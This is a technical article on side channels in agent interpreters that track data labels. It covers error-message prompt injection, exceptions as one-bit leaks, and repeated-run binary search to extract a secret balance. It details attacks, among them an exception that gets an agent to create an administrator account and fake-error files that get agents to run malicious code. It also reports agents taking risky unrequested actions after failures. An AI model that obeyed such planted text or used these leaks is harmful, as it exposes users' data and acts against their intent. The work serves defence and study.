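# Side channels through exceptions, error messages and iteration counts in agent interpreters

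## How an agent interpreter tracks data, and what an attacker can still observe or influence

An agent interpreter runs code that a language model has just written. For example, if a user asks an assistant to deal with an email, the model might write code that fetches the email, looks something up and sends a reply. The interpreter then runs that code and calls the tools it names. More careful designs also record where every value came from, so that the interpreter can refuse to email a secret to a stranger or to let a stranger's text determine who gets paid.

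Side channels bypass that record. Information can escape, or outside influence can get in, through how a program runs, including whether it fails, what the error report contains, how often a loop repeats, and how long the program takes. This can happen even when the record is correct for every ordinary value and no line of the program copies anything it shouldn't.

### Prompt injection and the two-model design

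Interpreters of this kind exist because of prompt injection. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, and it has to read things that other people wrote. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack as malicious data in that content that manipulates the model into unauthorised actions. For example, an email might tell the assistant to forward the whole mailbox to someone else. Willison (2025), the software developer who named the attack, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it works because the user's instructions and the outsider's text reach the model as a single stream of tokens, and nobody knows a reliable way to make the model obey one part and only read the other.

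Training models to resist prompt injection has helped but hasn't solved the problem. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models of the time. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The attackers could see the conversation and knew which tool call to provoke, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary outsider would achieve. Newer models do better on stock attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 with no other defence in place, and it resisted the attacks in all 949 tasks, though they warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work. Even a low success rate is a risk when an attacker can try many times. At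 0.5% per try, if tries were independent, about 140 emails would give the attacker an even chance of at least one success.

In April 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A planning model, which he calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted data, meaning anything an attacker may have written. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools and can only return values. The planning model refers to those values by name without seeing them, and ordinary software fills in their contents when a tool is called.

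This protects the plan but not the data. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an injected instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as written but sends the document to the attacker. Willison credits the discovery of this flaw to CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025. CaMeL addresses the flaw with a purpose-built interpreter. The planning model writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python, and the interpreter runs it while tracking which values derive from which.

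### Labels, sinks and the policy check

Take an agent that works for the owner of a small firm. The owner asks it to read the latest invoice in the inbox, compare it with the bank balance and write to the supplier. The planning model has seen that request and the descriptions of the tools, nothing else, and it writes:

```
email   = read_latest_email()
amount  = quarantined_model("What sum does this invoice ask for?", email)
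balance = get_bank_balance()
send_message(to=SUPPLIER, body=...)
```

`SUPPLIER` stands for an address that the owner gave in the request. The interpreter attaches a label to every value. One part of the label records who may read the value, the other whether an untrusted source influenced it:

| Value | Who may read it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `email`, `amount` | owner, supplier | untrusted |
| `balance` | owner | trusted |
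| text that the planning model wrote into the program | anyone | trusted |

When the program combines values, the interpreter gives the result a label at least as restrictive as each of theirs. Under the rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), if A, B and C may read one value and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read the combined value. A result is trusted only if every input was trusted. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that work across many requests, traces the two parts of the label to older computer security rules, Bell–LaPadula for secrets and Biba for trustworthiness.

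`send_message` is a sink, an operation that affects the outside world, and the interpreter checks the labels against a policy before any sink runs. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, has two rules that fit this example. The first is that every recipient must be permitted to read the message's contents. The second is that the decision to send and the address must come from trusted sources, though the wording of the message need not.

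If the last line instead puts the balance directly into the message, as `body=f"Our balance is {balance}"`, the body inherits the balance's label. That label permits only the owner to read it, and the recipient is the supplier, so the check refuses the call. The check also refuses to send the supplier a reply that the quarantined model drafted from both the email and the balance. An instruction hidden in the invoice could well cause the model to include the balance in the draft, but the refusal doesn't depend on whether it did. The interpreter doesn't examine the wording, only what data the draft derives from, so it would refuse a harmless draft too.

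A direct copy of this sort is called an explicit flow, a term much older than agents. *Information Flow Control in WebKit's JavaScript Bytecode* (2014), which describes the same technique in a browser's JavaScript engine, uses the term for information that moves by assignment or by arithmetic on values.

### When a secret decides which lines run

Replace the last line of the program with these two:

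```
if balance >= amount:
    send_message(to=SUPPLIER, body="We will pay on Friday.")
```

Neither the address nor the sentence in the body contains anything secret, and the planning model wrote the sentence before anyone had looked at the balance. But a supplier who receives the message learns that the balance is at least as large as the invoice, and one who expects a message and gets none can guess that the balance is smaller. That is one bit of information about the balance, and the supplier chose which bit by setting the amount on the invoice. Nobody attacked the planning model, which wrote a sensible program for an ordinary request.

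An implicit flow is information conveyed by which instructions run. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003), the standard survey of the field, lists implicit flows among covert channels, which carry information through mechanisms built for another purpose.

The usual remedy is to add a program-counter label, which is attached to the point of execution rather than to a value. When the interpreter enters a branch, it adds the condition's label to the program-counter label. Every value that the branch assigns and every sink that it calls then also carries that label. In the example, the condition depends on `balance` and `amount`, so inside the branch the program-counter label allows only the owner as reader and counts as untrusted. The policy check can now refuse the message either because the supplier may not learn about the balance or because a number from an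 untrusted email helped decide whether the message is sent.

Existing systems differ on whether they go this far. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines CaMeL with nearly the same program, an email whose sending depends on an account balance, and reports that CaMeL blocks it for this reason. FIDES guarantees only the absence of explicit flows, and Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can see the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from the agent's decisions. They argue that a full guarantee would make the agent less useful, because it would come close to forbidding every publicly visible action after the agent reads any secret. The invoice example gives this argument some support, since an interpreter that blocks the email is safe but prevents the agent from sending a message the owner asked for.

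### Noninterference

The full guarantee has a name, noninterference, and a definition that compares two runs of the same program. Let $x$ and $y$ be two sets of inputs. For secrecy, the program satisfies noninterference if

$$x =_{\text{public}} y \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Seen}(x) = \mathrm{Seen}(y)$$

so that whenever the inputs agree on everything public, a public observer sees the same thing in both runs. Integrity is the mirror image:

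$$x =_{\text{trusted}} y \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Trusted}(x) = \mathrm{Trusted}(y)$$

Here the inputs agree on everything trusted, and every result labelled trusted must come out the same, whatever the untrusted inputs were.

Without a policy check, the two-line program fails both tests. If the invoice is 20,000, the supplier receives a message when the balance is 40,000 but not when it is 15,000, so the secret balance affects what the public sees. With the balance held at 40,000, raising the invoice from 20,000 to 60,000 stops the message, so an untrusted number controls an action that was supposed to depend only on trusted data.

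The definition compares runs, so watching a single run can't show whether it holds. Sabelfeld and Myers describe confidentiality as a property of all the paths a program could take. An interpreter follows only one of those paths, which causes much of the trouble with side channels. Most proofs also establish only a slightly weaker property, termination-insensitive noninterference, which ignores information leaked by a run's failure to finish. Garby and colleagues prove a theorem of this type for LLMbda, their formal language for agents.

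The symmetry between secrecy and integrity is limited. Noninterference for integrity guarantees only that outsiders didn't influence a program's results, so the program can still corrupt them through its own bugs.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL as offering a weaker property, control-flow integrity. Only trusted input determines the program, so untrusted data can't add a tool call that the planning model didn't write. But untrusted data can still affect which existing branch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation. Under the definition above, it is a violation unless a policy check blocks the sink at the end of the branch.

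### What the attacker controls and sees

Most of this work shares the threat model in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), in which the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trusted. The attacker writes data, such as an email, a web page or a record that some tool returns, but not the plan. In the example, the attacker is the supplier or someone posing as the supplier. Costa and colleagues add that the attacker cannot read the queries to the models or the models' answers, but can observe the effects of certain tool calls.

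An attacker can own the mailbox that receives an agent's message, or run the web server from which the agent fetches a page. The server's log records the time of every request, so the attacker can measure the gap between two requests. The formal model of Costa and colleagues leaves out timing and the size of network packets. Any such model has to leave something out, and Sabelfeld and Myers point out that a system protects secrets only relative to an account of what attackers can observe. Their example is the smart card, which can leak secrets through the current it draws from a terminal that the attacker may control.

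*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model itself as untrusted and leaves enforcement to the software around it. Its disagreement with designs that trust the planning model is smaller than it looks, because those designs trust the model only as long as it never reads the attacker's text.

An attacker can therefore try to leak a secret, such as the balance, or steer the planning model into writing a program the attacker prefers. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated steering with three connected CaMeL agents, all running GPT-5.2. They asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The instruction had no effect on the programs of the two agents that handled the data only as values. But the last agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so its planning model read the planted text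 and wrote a program that included an extra email to an outside address. Across five models on their benchmark, CaMeL agents connected in this way cut the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded used this route. They had switched off the data policies for these tests. A policy check might have caught the extra email, but the attacker would still have influenced the planning model.

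A single agent can open a similar route through its retry loop. Programs that language models write often fail, and when one does, the software around the interpreter reports the failure to the planning model, asks for a new program and runs it. In CaMeL, according to Garby and colleagues, this loop is ordinary Python outside the part that tracks labels. The report's contents, and the fact that there is a report, reach the planning model without a label.

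### The channels

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a short industry critique, name loop counts, exceptions and timing as gaps in CaMeL, without testing any of them. Separating the words of an error from the fact of it, and adding refusals, gives five channels:

- Error text: an operation fails on data that the attacker wrote, and the error message carries some of that data to the planning model, which may take it for an instruction; *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) traces one privilege escalation that runs through an exception.
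- The fact of an error: a program that fails only when the balance is above some figure reveals one bit by failing, even if the message is blank.
- A policy refusal: the interpreter blocks an action, and the agent's next visible action differs because of it, a pattern that *Causality Laundering* (2026) defines as a leak in its own right although no data passed between the two actions.
- A loop count: a program that fetches a page once for every thousand in the account writes the balance, to the nearest thousand, into the log of whoever runs the server.
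- Running time: a branch that takes longer when the balance is high lengthens the gap between two requests, and the attacker needs only a clock to read it.

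## Error text that reaches the planning model

When an error report contains text that an attacker chose, the retry loop passes that text to the planning model, which decides what the agent does next and is never supposed to read it. Error text can carry whole sentences, while most side channels leak a bit or a number at a time.

### Where the attacker's words come from

Suppose the planning model in the invoice example wants a whole number to compare with the balance, and writes:

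```
amount = int(quarantined_model("What sum does this invoice ask for?", email))
```

The quarantined model answers `12,400`. Python's `int()` can't handle the comma, so the program stops with this message:

```
ValueError: invalid literal for int() with base 10: '12,400'
```

The quotation helps the planning model see what went wrong and write a new program that removes the comma. But the supplier wrote the invoice, and an instruction planted in it may get the quarantined model to return a sentence instead of a sum. Python then quotes that sentence in the error message. The standard Python interpreter cuts the quotation off after 200 characters, which still leaves room for a short instruction. A `KeyError`, which Python raises when a program looks up an entry that a table doesn't contain, prints the missing key in full. If the program looks up the supplier's name in the owner's address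 book, the supplier only has to write an instruction in place of the name on the invoice.

The string has an untrusted label, but it loses that label in a retry loop like the one Garby and colleagues describe in CaMeL. Any text that the planning model then writes into a new program counts as trusted and public. If the model copies an address from an error report into that program, the interpreter labels the address as trusted, and the policy check accepts it as a recipient. Secrets can lose their labels in the same way. If the bank returns the balance as `48,210.55` and `int()` fails on it, the planning model sees the balance in the error message, and a new program that contains the figure as a constant can send it to anyone.

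Tools also write error reports, and a malicious tool can put anything in them. A benign tool may pass on text written by an outsider. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, quotes the offending value when it can't convert text to a number. A tool that fetches web pages may return the text of an error page written by whoever runs the server. So even an attacker who can't modify the database tool can get text into an error report by filling in a web form whose contents end up in the database.

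Ordinary data can also look like an error report. A file might begin with "access denied" and then describe a remedy, even though the tool read the file successfully. An agent that relies on a single model receives those words in the tool's reply, and the model may treat them as the tool's own error report. A planning model that never receives file contents is less exposed, because a fake error can reach it only if a real error message quotes the file or if the program deliberately returns data so that the model can adjust the plan.

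### An exception that created an administrator account

In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues attacked agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools. An ordinary MCP agent calls one tool, reads the reply and decides on the next call, whereas a code-executing agent writes a single program that makes all the calls, and has a retry loop for programs that fail.

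The researchers built a database server that recorded who could open which doors, with tools to inspect the database, query it, add users and grant access. The user asked who could open door C. The agent's program first called the inspection tool, which returned a correct description of the tables and then raised an exception. The exception's text began like a normal database error but went on to instruct the model to create an administrator account with full access. The retry loop copied this text word for word into the model's context, and the regenerated program added the new user and granted it access before running the query about door C. The program called only tools the agent was allowed to use, so the sandbox did not block any of the calls.

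Felendler and colleagues ran the attack on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and report consistent success rates across the two. They don't give the rates, so the experiment shows that the attack can work but not how often. Both models are well behind current ones. The attacker had full control of the database server's replies, which is more than most designs for label-tracking interpreters assume.

The agent in this experiment tracked no labels, but labels alone wouldn't necessarily have helped. The planning model wrote the new account's name and access rights into the second program, so an interpreter would have treated them as trusted, and a policy check would have had no obvious basis for refusing them. Labels could have helped only if they survived the retry loop. The researchers did try one defence, in which a second model screens exceptions before the planning model reads them. It blocked the attack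 in every trial, but nobody tested it against an attacker who knew about it.

Felendler and colleagues also claim that the attack only works on code-executing agents. They argue that an ordinary MCP agent treats an exception as feedback that can't execute, so the exception can't change anything through a regenerated program. They give no figures for an ordinary agent that receives the same exception. Their argument is correct about programs, but an ordinary agent can respond to an error by calling another tool, and a single call to the add-user tool would create the same account.

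### Ordinary tool-calling agents are exposed too

*VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) tests ordinary agents with no generated program. The agent has five tools, for searching code, sending email, reading files, making web requests and logging in. The attacker controls the search tool's replies but can't change the system prompt or the user's messages. When the agent searches, the tool returns an error containing an instruction to email a list of the user's files to an outside address. The system prompt is neutral and lets the model decide what to do when a tool fails. The attack counts as successful if the model sends the email or, in the minority of responses without a tool call, proposes sending it.

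For comparison, the researchers put a similar instruction into three replies that reported success and included plausible search results. This is ordinary prompt injection through a tool. They then took one error message as a starting point and varied it along seven dimensions:

- the type of error, such as an expired login or a failed compliance check;
- the framing of the instruction, for example as an order, a fix or something that has already happened;
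- official-looking markers, such as reference numbers and department names;
- the position of the instruction within the message;
- generic names or names that fit the MCP world;
- urgency;
- wording, which a language model changed while keeping the rest the same.

The three most successful variants of each generation became the parents of the next. The counts below follow from the percentages that Patel and Pai report:

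| Model | Ordinary injections that worked | Original error message | All error messages that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 3 | worked | 11 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 3 | failed | 9 of 39 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 of 3 | worked | 26 of 39 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 2 of 3 | failed | 26 of 40 |

In the headline result, injections placed in an error message succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 16.7% for ordinary injections, and mutation raised the rate to 100% on every model. The first comparison rests on only two successes in four cases against two in twelve. If the cases were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. On Qwen3-Coder, ordinary injections did better than the unmutated error message.

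The 100% figure is for the best of roughly 40 error messages on each model, and nobody tried to improve the three ordinary injections in the same way. A fairer comparison uses all 158 error messages, of which 72 (46%) worked. That is still well above the 16.7% for ordinary injections, but it somewhat overstates how well error messages work, because later variants were based on earlier successful ones.

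Of the changes in the first generation, only putting the instruction between the explanation of the error and a harmless closing sentence worked on all four models. Changing the error type to either a failed compliance check or a rate limit worked on three. Official-looking markers and urgency helped little. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack worked without them but failed when the researchers added either a reference number or urgency. They tested only one message per condition, so this difference could easily be noise.

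A model can also notice an attack and still carry it out. GPT-5.5 flagged the instruction as suspicious in about four of the nine cases in which it complied, while GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder never flagged it. Across the models, the agent also abandoned the search it was supposed to make for the user in 80% of successful attacks.

Patel and Pai then tried the same messages on two finished products, Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. No attack succeeded, although error messages had worked on both underlying models, and both products flagged the instructions as attempts to steal data. The researchers attribute this partly to the products' guardrails, which were instruction files for the repository and checks that ask the user to approve risky commands. They also credit the products' built-in code search, which let the agent ignore the broken tool and finish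 the job. They suspect the attacks might have succeeded without the built-in search, but they didn't test this, so it is unclear how much the guardrails contributed.

Evidence published four months earlier also supports Felendler and colleagues' claim. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a "false error" attack on ordinary MCP agents, in which a malicious tool returns a made-up error saying that the agent must follow an instruction to get its result. The attack succeeded 39% of the time on average across ten models, but the rate varied widely: 1.3% for GPT-5, 66% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 85% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Such messages have since become a standard baseline. *A2M* (2026) compares its more elaborate attacks on MCP agents with fixed replies that report a failed validation or a missing configuration and then list recovery steps.

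So the claim of exclusivity is wrong, but a narrower version of it is true. In a code-executing agent, the model can read one error and write a program with several harmful calls, which run together without the model or the user looking at each result. An ordinary agent goes back to the model after every call, so the model and anyone supervising it have more chances to stop.

### Data that imitates an error report

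In the experiments so far, the attacker controlled a tool. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025), the attacker needed only a file or a web page. The paper tests attacks on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three frameworks in which several agents share a task. In most of the set-ups, an orchestrating model assigns the steps and uses the agents' reports to decide what to do next.

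In the simplest version, the user asks to see a file that contains a fake security error, which states that the file must be run as a program before anyone can read it. The file-reading agent reports this as a failure, so the attacker's text reaches the orchestrator as another agent's error report instead of as data from a file. The orchestrator then tells the code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker remote control of the machine.

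Attacks using a malicious web page with imitation Python errors, website errors or plain "access denied" notices had average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the framework and orchestrator. Three standard injection templates succeeded 0% or 1% of the time where the researchers tested them. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and smaller versions of the two, so the rates are weak evidence about present systems. The gap is still informative because models of that generation ignored ordinary injected commands but would run malicious code to get past a fictitious error.

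*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that runs the agent's plan in a label-tracking interpreter and asks the user before private data goes to a new recipient. One of its seven test attacks is a faux error. The attacker replaces a file's contents with a message claiming that the file system isn't working and that the fix is to send a list of all files to an outside address. The attack applies to 11 of the 20 tasks in the test suite.

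An unprotected agent running GPT-5.6-Sol failed against each of the seven attacks, including the faux error, on some tasks. GAAP blocked every attack on every task. Two other defences each let five attacks through on some tasks. One has a second model judge every tool call, and the other, Conseca, has an isolated model write a policy for the calls.

GAAP's result depends on what leaves the system, and a model may still believe the fake error. Stanley and colleagues state that GAAP protects confidentiality and doesn't try to protect integrity. The file list can't go to the attacker without the user's permission, but the fake error could still make the agent do something harmful that discloses nothing. The administrator account in Felendler and colleagues' experiment is an integrity failure of this kind.

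### Do models give errors special authority?

Patel and Pai propose that error messages have "implicit authority". They suggest that a failure switches the model into a corrective mode, in which it looks for a recovery step and treats the error text as instructions instead of data to examine. Triedman and colleagues give a similar but more modest explanation: the attack exploits the same responsiveness to errors that makes these systems useful.

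There is good evidence that errors change agents' behaviour even without an attacker. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) ran agents 2,000 times with simulated faults such as missing files, denied permissions and nonexistent web pages. In 65% of the runs, the agent did something they rated medium or high risk. They counted 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 in runs with errors, compared with 0.41 in successful runs without errors. After a server repeatedly rejected one agent's requests because it had made too many, the agent found the site owner's email address and sent an unsolicited message asking for the file.

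Those errors contained no planted instructions, so obedience to the text can't explain the result. The study does show that agents go to great lengths to finish a task after a failure. An agent trying to recover may well accept a suggested way forward that it would otherwise have questioned. It might then follow an instruction because doing so appears to give the user what they asked for, whoever wrote it, and not because the text seems to have authority.

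The main comparison in Patel and Pai can't separate the two explanations. In their printed example of an ordinary injection, the tool's reply already contains the search results, along with a request that the model send them on for indexing. The error message contains no results and makes sending a file list a condition for trying again. The two messages therefore differ in status, in the action requested and in whether compliance seems to help the user.

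A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer. It presented the same instructions either in a structured error record or as plain text, with 15 pairs for each of two models, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the researchers read the models' reasoning. GLM-5.1 treated the instruction as a necessary procedure in 53% of the cases with an error record and in none of those with plain text. This difference mostly reflects formatting rather than authority, because at least some of the plain-text versions were evidently errors too. In one printed trace GLM-5.1 calls the plain text an "error message", and in another Gemini quotes its statement about an exceeded rate limit. The researchers had also picked messages that had already worked at least once as error records. They call the corrective mode speculative and say that testing it requires studying the models' internals.

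Another possibility is that errors work because of where they appear and whom they sound like. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models infer who is speaking from style, position and explicit declarations in the text, even when these cues conflict with the markers that formally separate user, tool and system. A model then represents injected text internally as coming from the role the text imitates, and gives it that role's privileges. If this is right, an error message works better the more it sounds like the system or its operator, and text that imitates the user should work about as well.

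The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough comparison, because it puts the same instruction into the same kind of tool reply with different introductions. Text that pretended to be from the user succeeded 46% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the false error, which counts against errors being uniquely effective. However, the false error did better on four of the ten models, including the three that completed the most user tasks (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet). Perhaps more capable agents are more likely to try to repair a failure, but the introductions also differ in wording, and on GPT-5 both rates were close to zero.

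A cleaner experiment would keep the instruction, its wording and its position fixed, and vary separately whether the tool reports an error and whether the user's results are missing. The explanations then predict different things:

| Tool reply | If errors have authority | If the blocked task matters |
|---|---|---|
| success, results included | low compliance | low compliance |
| error, results included | high | low |
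| success, results missing | low | high |
| error, results missing | high | high |

An error can still include the results, as when a tool returns its data with a warning that a later step failed. If neither factor changes compliance, the instruction's position in the context probably explains why the model complies. Moving the instruction to the middle of a successful reply would test position directly, but Patel and Pai didn't do this. If the instruction works as well there as in an error, their best attack succeeds because of position.

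The probes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* could test the remaining explanation. The researchers build them by putting identical neutral text inside each role marker and measuring how the model's internal state differs. Applying a probe to an error message would show whether the model represents it as a tool's reply or as something with more authority, and whether that representation predicts compliance. About 40 independent trials for each model and condition would be enough to detect a difference as large as 17% versus 46%, 80% of the time.

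The experiment should also test what happens when an attacker's words reach the planning model of a label-tracking agent interpreter through a real exception. None of these studies does this. The text would arrive with a request to fix the program, in a context that otherwise contains only the user's request and the system's own text, rather than as one tool reply among many. Each of the explanations gives some reason to expect models to comply more in that setting. Nobody has yet measured whether current models do, or whether removing the quoted data would prevent many successful repairs.

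## An exception as a one-bit signal, and retry loops that repeat it

An interpreter can leak a secret even if it deletes the entire error message, because the failure itself carries information. An outsider can detect the failure without an error report, because a program that stops halfway also stops making requests that outsiders can see.

### A malformed value that depends on the balance

Suppose the owner of the small firm asks the agent to work out how much of the latest invoice the firm can pay today, and then to fetch the supplier's payment page. The planning model writes:

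```
email   = read_latest_email()
balance = get_bank_balance()
payable = int(quarantined_model("How much of this invoice can we pay today?", email, balance))
page    = fetch(PAYMENT_PAGE)
```

`PAYMENT_PAGE` is an address that the owner gave in the request. To keep the numbers small, let the balance be a whole number of thousands from 0 to 1,023. The supplier runs the web server and has planted an instruction in the invoice: answer with a number if the balance is 511 or less, and with a word otherwise. The attack then runs as follows:

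1. The quarantined model receives the invoice and the balance in one call, because the question needs both.
2. It follows the planted instruction and returns a number or a word, depending on the balance.
3. The interpreter labels the answer correctly, as untrusted and readable only by the owner.
4. `int()` converts a number but raises an exception if it gets a word.
5. After a successful conversion, the program fetches the payment page and the supplier's server logs the request. After an exception, the program stops and the log stays empty.

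The supplier now knows whether the balance is above 511. The request contains nothing secret, and its address came from the owner and has a trusted, public label, so the policy check allows it. The program also has no `if`, so an interpreter that raises the program-counter label only at explicit branches never raises it here. But an operation that can fail is an implicit branch, because every later line runs only if the operation succeeds.

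Tallam and Miller say this kind of leak reveals one bit per execution. They suggest that operations return a record marked as a success or an error instead of raising an exception. The record still carries the bit, but the program now has to test it with an ordinary `if`, which program-counter labels can track.

### What the attack needs

The supplier writes only the invoice, so the attack works only if the planning model writes a suitable program. In particular, the program has to pass the secret and the attacker's text to the quarantined model in the same call. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, makes the worst-case assumption that the attacker can make the answer to such a call any function of the query's contents, including secrets. If the query contains only the invoice, no planted instruction can make the answer depend on the balance. The planning model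 therefore avoids this attack if its program requests only the invoice's total and then does the arithmetic in code, though the attacker still controls the total.

The program also has to use the answer in an operation that can fail, followed by a request that the attacker can see. Forcing the quarantined model to return a whole number would prevent the failure in the example, but a valid number can still cause an error on a later line, for instance if the program divides by it and it is zero.

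The supplier's log might be empty because the balance is high, but also because the network failed, the planning model wrote a different program or the owner never made the request. An attacker who can guess the owner's request and knows which planning model the agent uses could run that model many times to see what programs it usually writes. A logged request is ambiguous too, because if the quarantined model ignores the planted instruction, it returns a valid number and the program fetches the page, just as it would with a low balance.

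### Termination-insensitive noninterference

Termination-insensitive noninterference, the weaker property that most proofs establish, permits this leak by definition. It requires matching public results only from runs that finish:

$$x =_{\text{public}} y \ \text{ and both runs finish} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Result}(x) = \mathrm{Result}(y)$$

Here $\mathrm{Result}$ is the public part of the program's final state. In the example, the program finishes if the balance is 400 and fails if it is 600, so the definition doesn't constrain this pair. Any two balances up to 511 lead to the same public result, a fetched page. The program therefore satisfies the definition, although it reveals which half of the range the balance is in.

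Theorists usually model a program's failure to finish as an endless loop. In *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (2008), Askarov, Hunt and colleagues point out that an uncaught exception or a memory overflow causes the same problem.

The theorem of Garby and colleagues extends this property to programs that sample from a language model. Designers settle for the property because the stricter alternatives are to prove that a program always finishes, which is difficult, or to forbid whatever might stop it from finishing, such as any loop whose length depends on a secret. Forbidding these operations would be even more restrictive in a Python-like language, because conversions, divisions and table lookups can all fail. After any such operation on the balance, the interpreter would have to block every action that an outsider could see, so the agent could hardly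 do anything useful with the balance and then contact the supplier.

Recent work on agents makes similar exclusions. The weakest attacker that Dongol considers compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between consecutive reads, so a missing fetch falls outside the comparison. Dongol also considers stronger attackers, who can see when each step happens or which requests the monitor refused.

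### More than one bit from a single run

People often defend the weaker property by arguing that a program either finishes or doesn't, so each run leaks at most one bit. Askarov and colleagues showed that this is true only of programs that produce no visible output before they end. Their counterexample, in Python-like form, is:

```
for i in range(MAX):
    output(i)
    if i == secret:
        loop_forever()
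```

If the numbers stop at 700, the secret is 700. Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, then the established information-flow checkers for Java, Caml and Ada, all accept programs like this. They do so because the outer loop doesn't depend on the secret, and the `if` neither outputs anything nor changes a public variable.

Programs with output also need a better definition, because the simple one ignores every run that doesn't finish, so it would accept a program that publishes the secret and then loops forever. Askarov and colleagues' definition applies to each output in turn. It allows an observer to learn something from the fact that another output appears, but nothing more from its value. If a deterministic program satisfies this definition, then for fixed public inputs the secret affects only where the sequence of outputs stops.

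This limits the leak. An observer who watches for up to $t$ outputs can see the sequence stop after any number from 0 to $t-1$, or see all $t$ outputs. That makes $t+1$ possible observations, so the run reveals at most $\log_2(t+1)$ bits. To be sure of identifying any $N$-bit secret, the observer needs at least $2^N-1$ outputs. The counterexample, which tries the possible values by brute force, therefore leaks about as much as a program of this type can. If the secret is uniformly random, the observer's chance of guessing it after $t$ outputs is at most $(t+1)/2^N$.

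For a balance from 0 to 1,023, brute force takes up to 1,023 outputs, or about 17 minutes at one web request per second. Askarov and colleagues leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds on a 3 GHz machine, and estimated that a credit card number, with about 50 unknown bits, would take 18 and a half days. At the same speed, a random 128-bit key would take around $10^{22}$ years. Their program was this fast because it only wrote each number to a memory location that another process monitored. An agent making one web request per second would take up to 136 years to leak the 32-bit number.

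The limit on guessing offers less protection when the secret isn't random. An attacker who already knows that the balance is probably between 40 and 60 has only about 20 values to distinguish.

### Repeated runs

Brute force stops being the best available method once the attacker can rerun the program with different input. Birgisson and Sabelfeld (2011), in *Multi-run security*, studied programs that output nothing until they end, so that a single run leaks at most one bit. They compared a fixed test of the secret, a test of whether the secret equals the attacker's guess, and a test of one binary digit that the attacker selects. Applied to the balance and to a random 128-bit key, the tests give:

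| What makes the program fail | What another run adds | Runs to find the balance | Runs to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fixed test of the secret | nothing, unless the secret changes | impossible | impossible |
| the secret equals the attacker's guess | rules out one value | up to 1,023 | up to $2^{128}-1$ |
| a digit or threshold that the attacker chooses | halves the possibilities | 10 | 128 |

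The malformed value is in the last row, because the supplier can put a new threshold in each invoice. Say the balance is 700. The program fails with a threshold of 511, so the balance is between 512 and 1,023. The next invoice uses 767, and this time the program fetches the page, which leaves 512 to 767. A threshold of 639 makes it fail again and leaves 640 to 767. Each run halves the range, and after the tenth only 700 is left. No method based on yes-or-no answers can guarantee the result in fewer runs, because nine answers have only 512 combinations.

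Guessing a 128-bit key by brute force is infeasible, but if a program gives the key and the attacker's text to the same quarantined model, the attacker could recover the key in 128 runs by testing one bit per run. Birgisson and Sabelfeld extracted about one bit per second from a program that Jif had certified, using a modest desktop computer. At that rate, a credit card number would leak in under a minute. They also mention a real attack on ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework, in which the attacker got around its encryption by comparing error messages across many requests.

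Some formal criteria can't distinguish a slow leak from a fast one. Dongol's criterion compares each agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan but whose model never obeys planted instructions, and it accepts any leak the reference agent already has. Suppose the plan, by design, tells a correspondent whether their guess at a code is right. For any two codes, some guess distinguishes them, so the criterion also accepts an injection that makes the agent send the entire code at once. Dongol points out this weakness and defines a stricter version, in which the reference agent's inputs can't depend on the secrets.

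Birgisson and Sabelfeld's remedy uses both halves of the label. It lets a secret or the attacker's data affect whether a program finishes, but not a value that combines the two. They prove that a program following this rule leaks at most one bit about a fixed secret, however often the attacker reruns the program. In the invoice example, the quarantined model's answer is both secret and untrusted, so correct labels are enough for an interpreter to identify the dangerous conversion.

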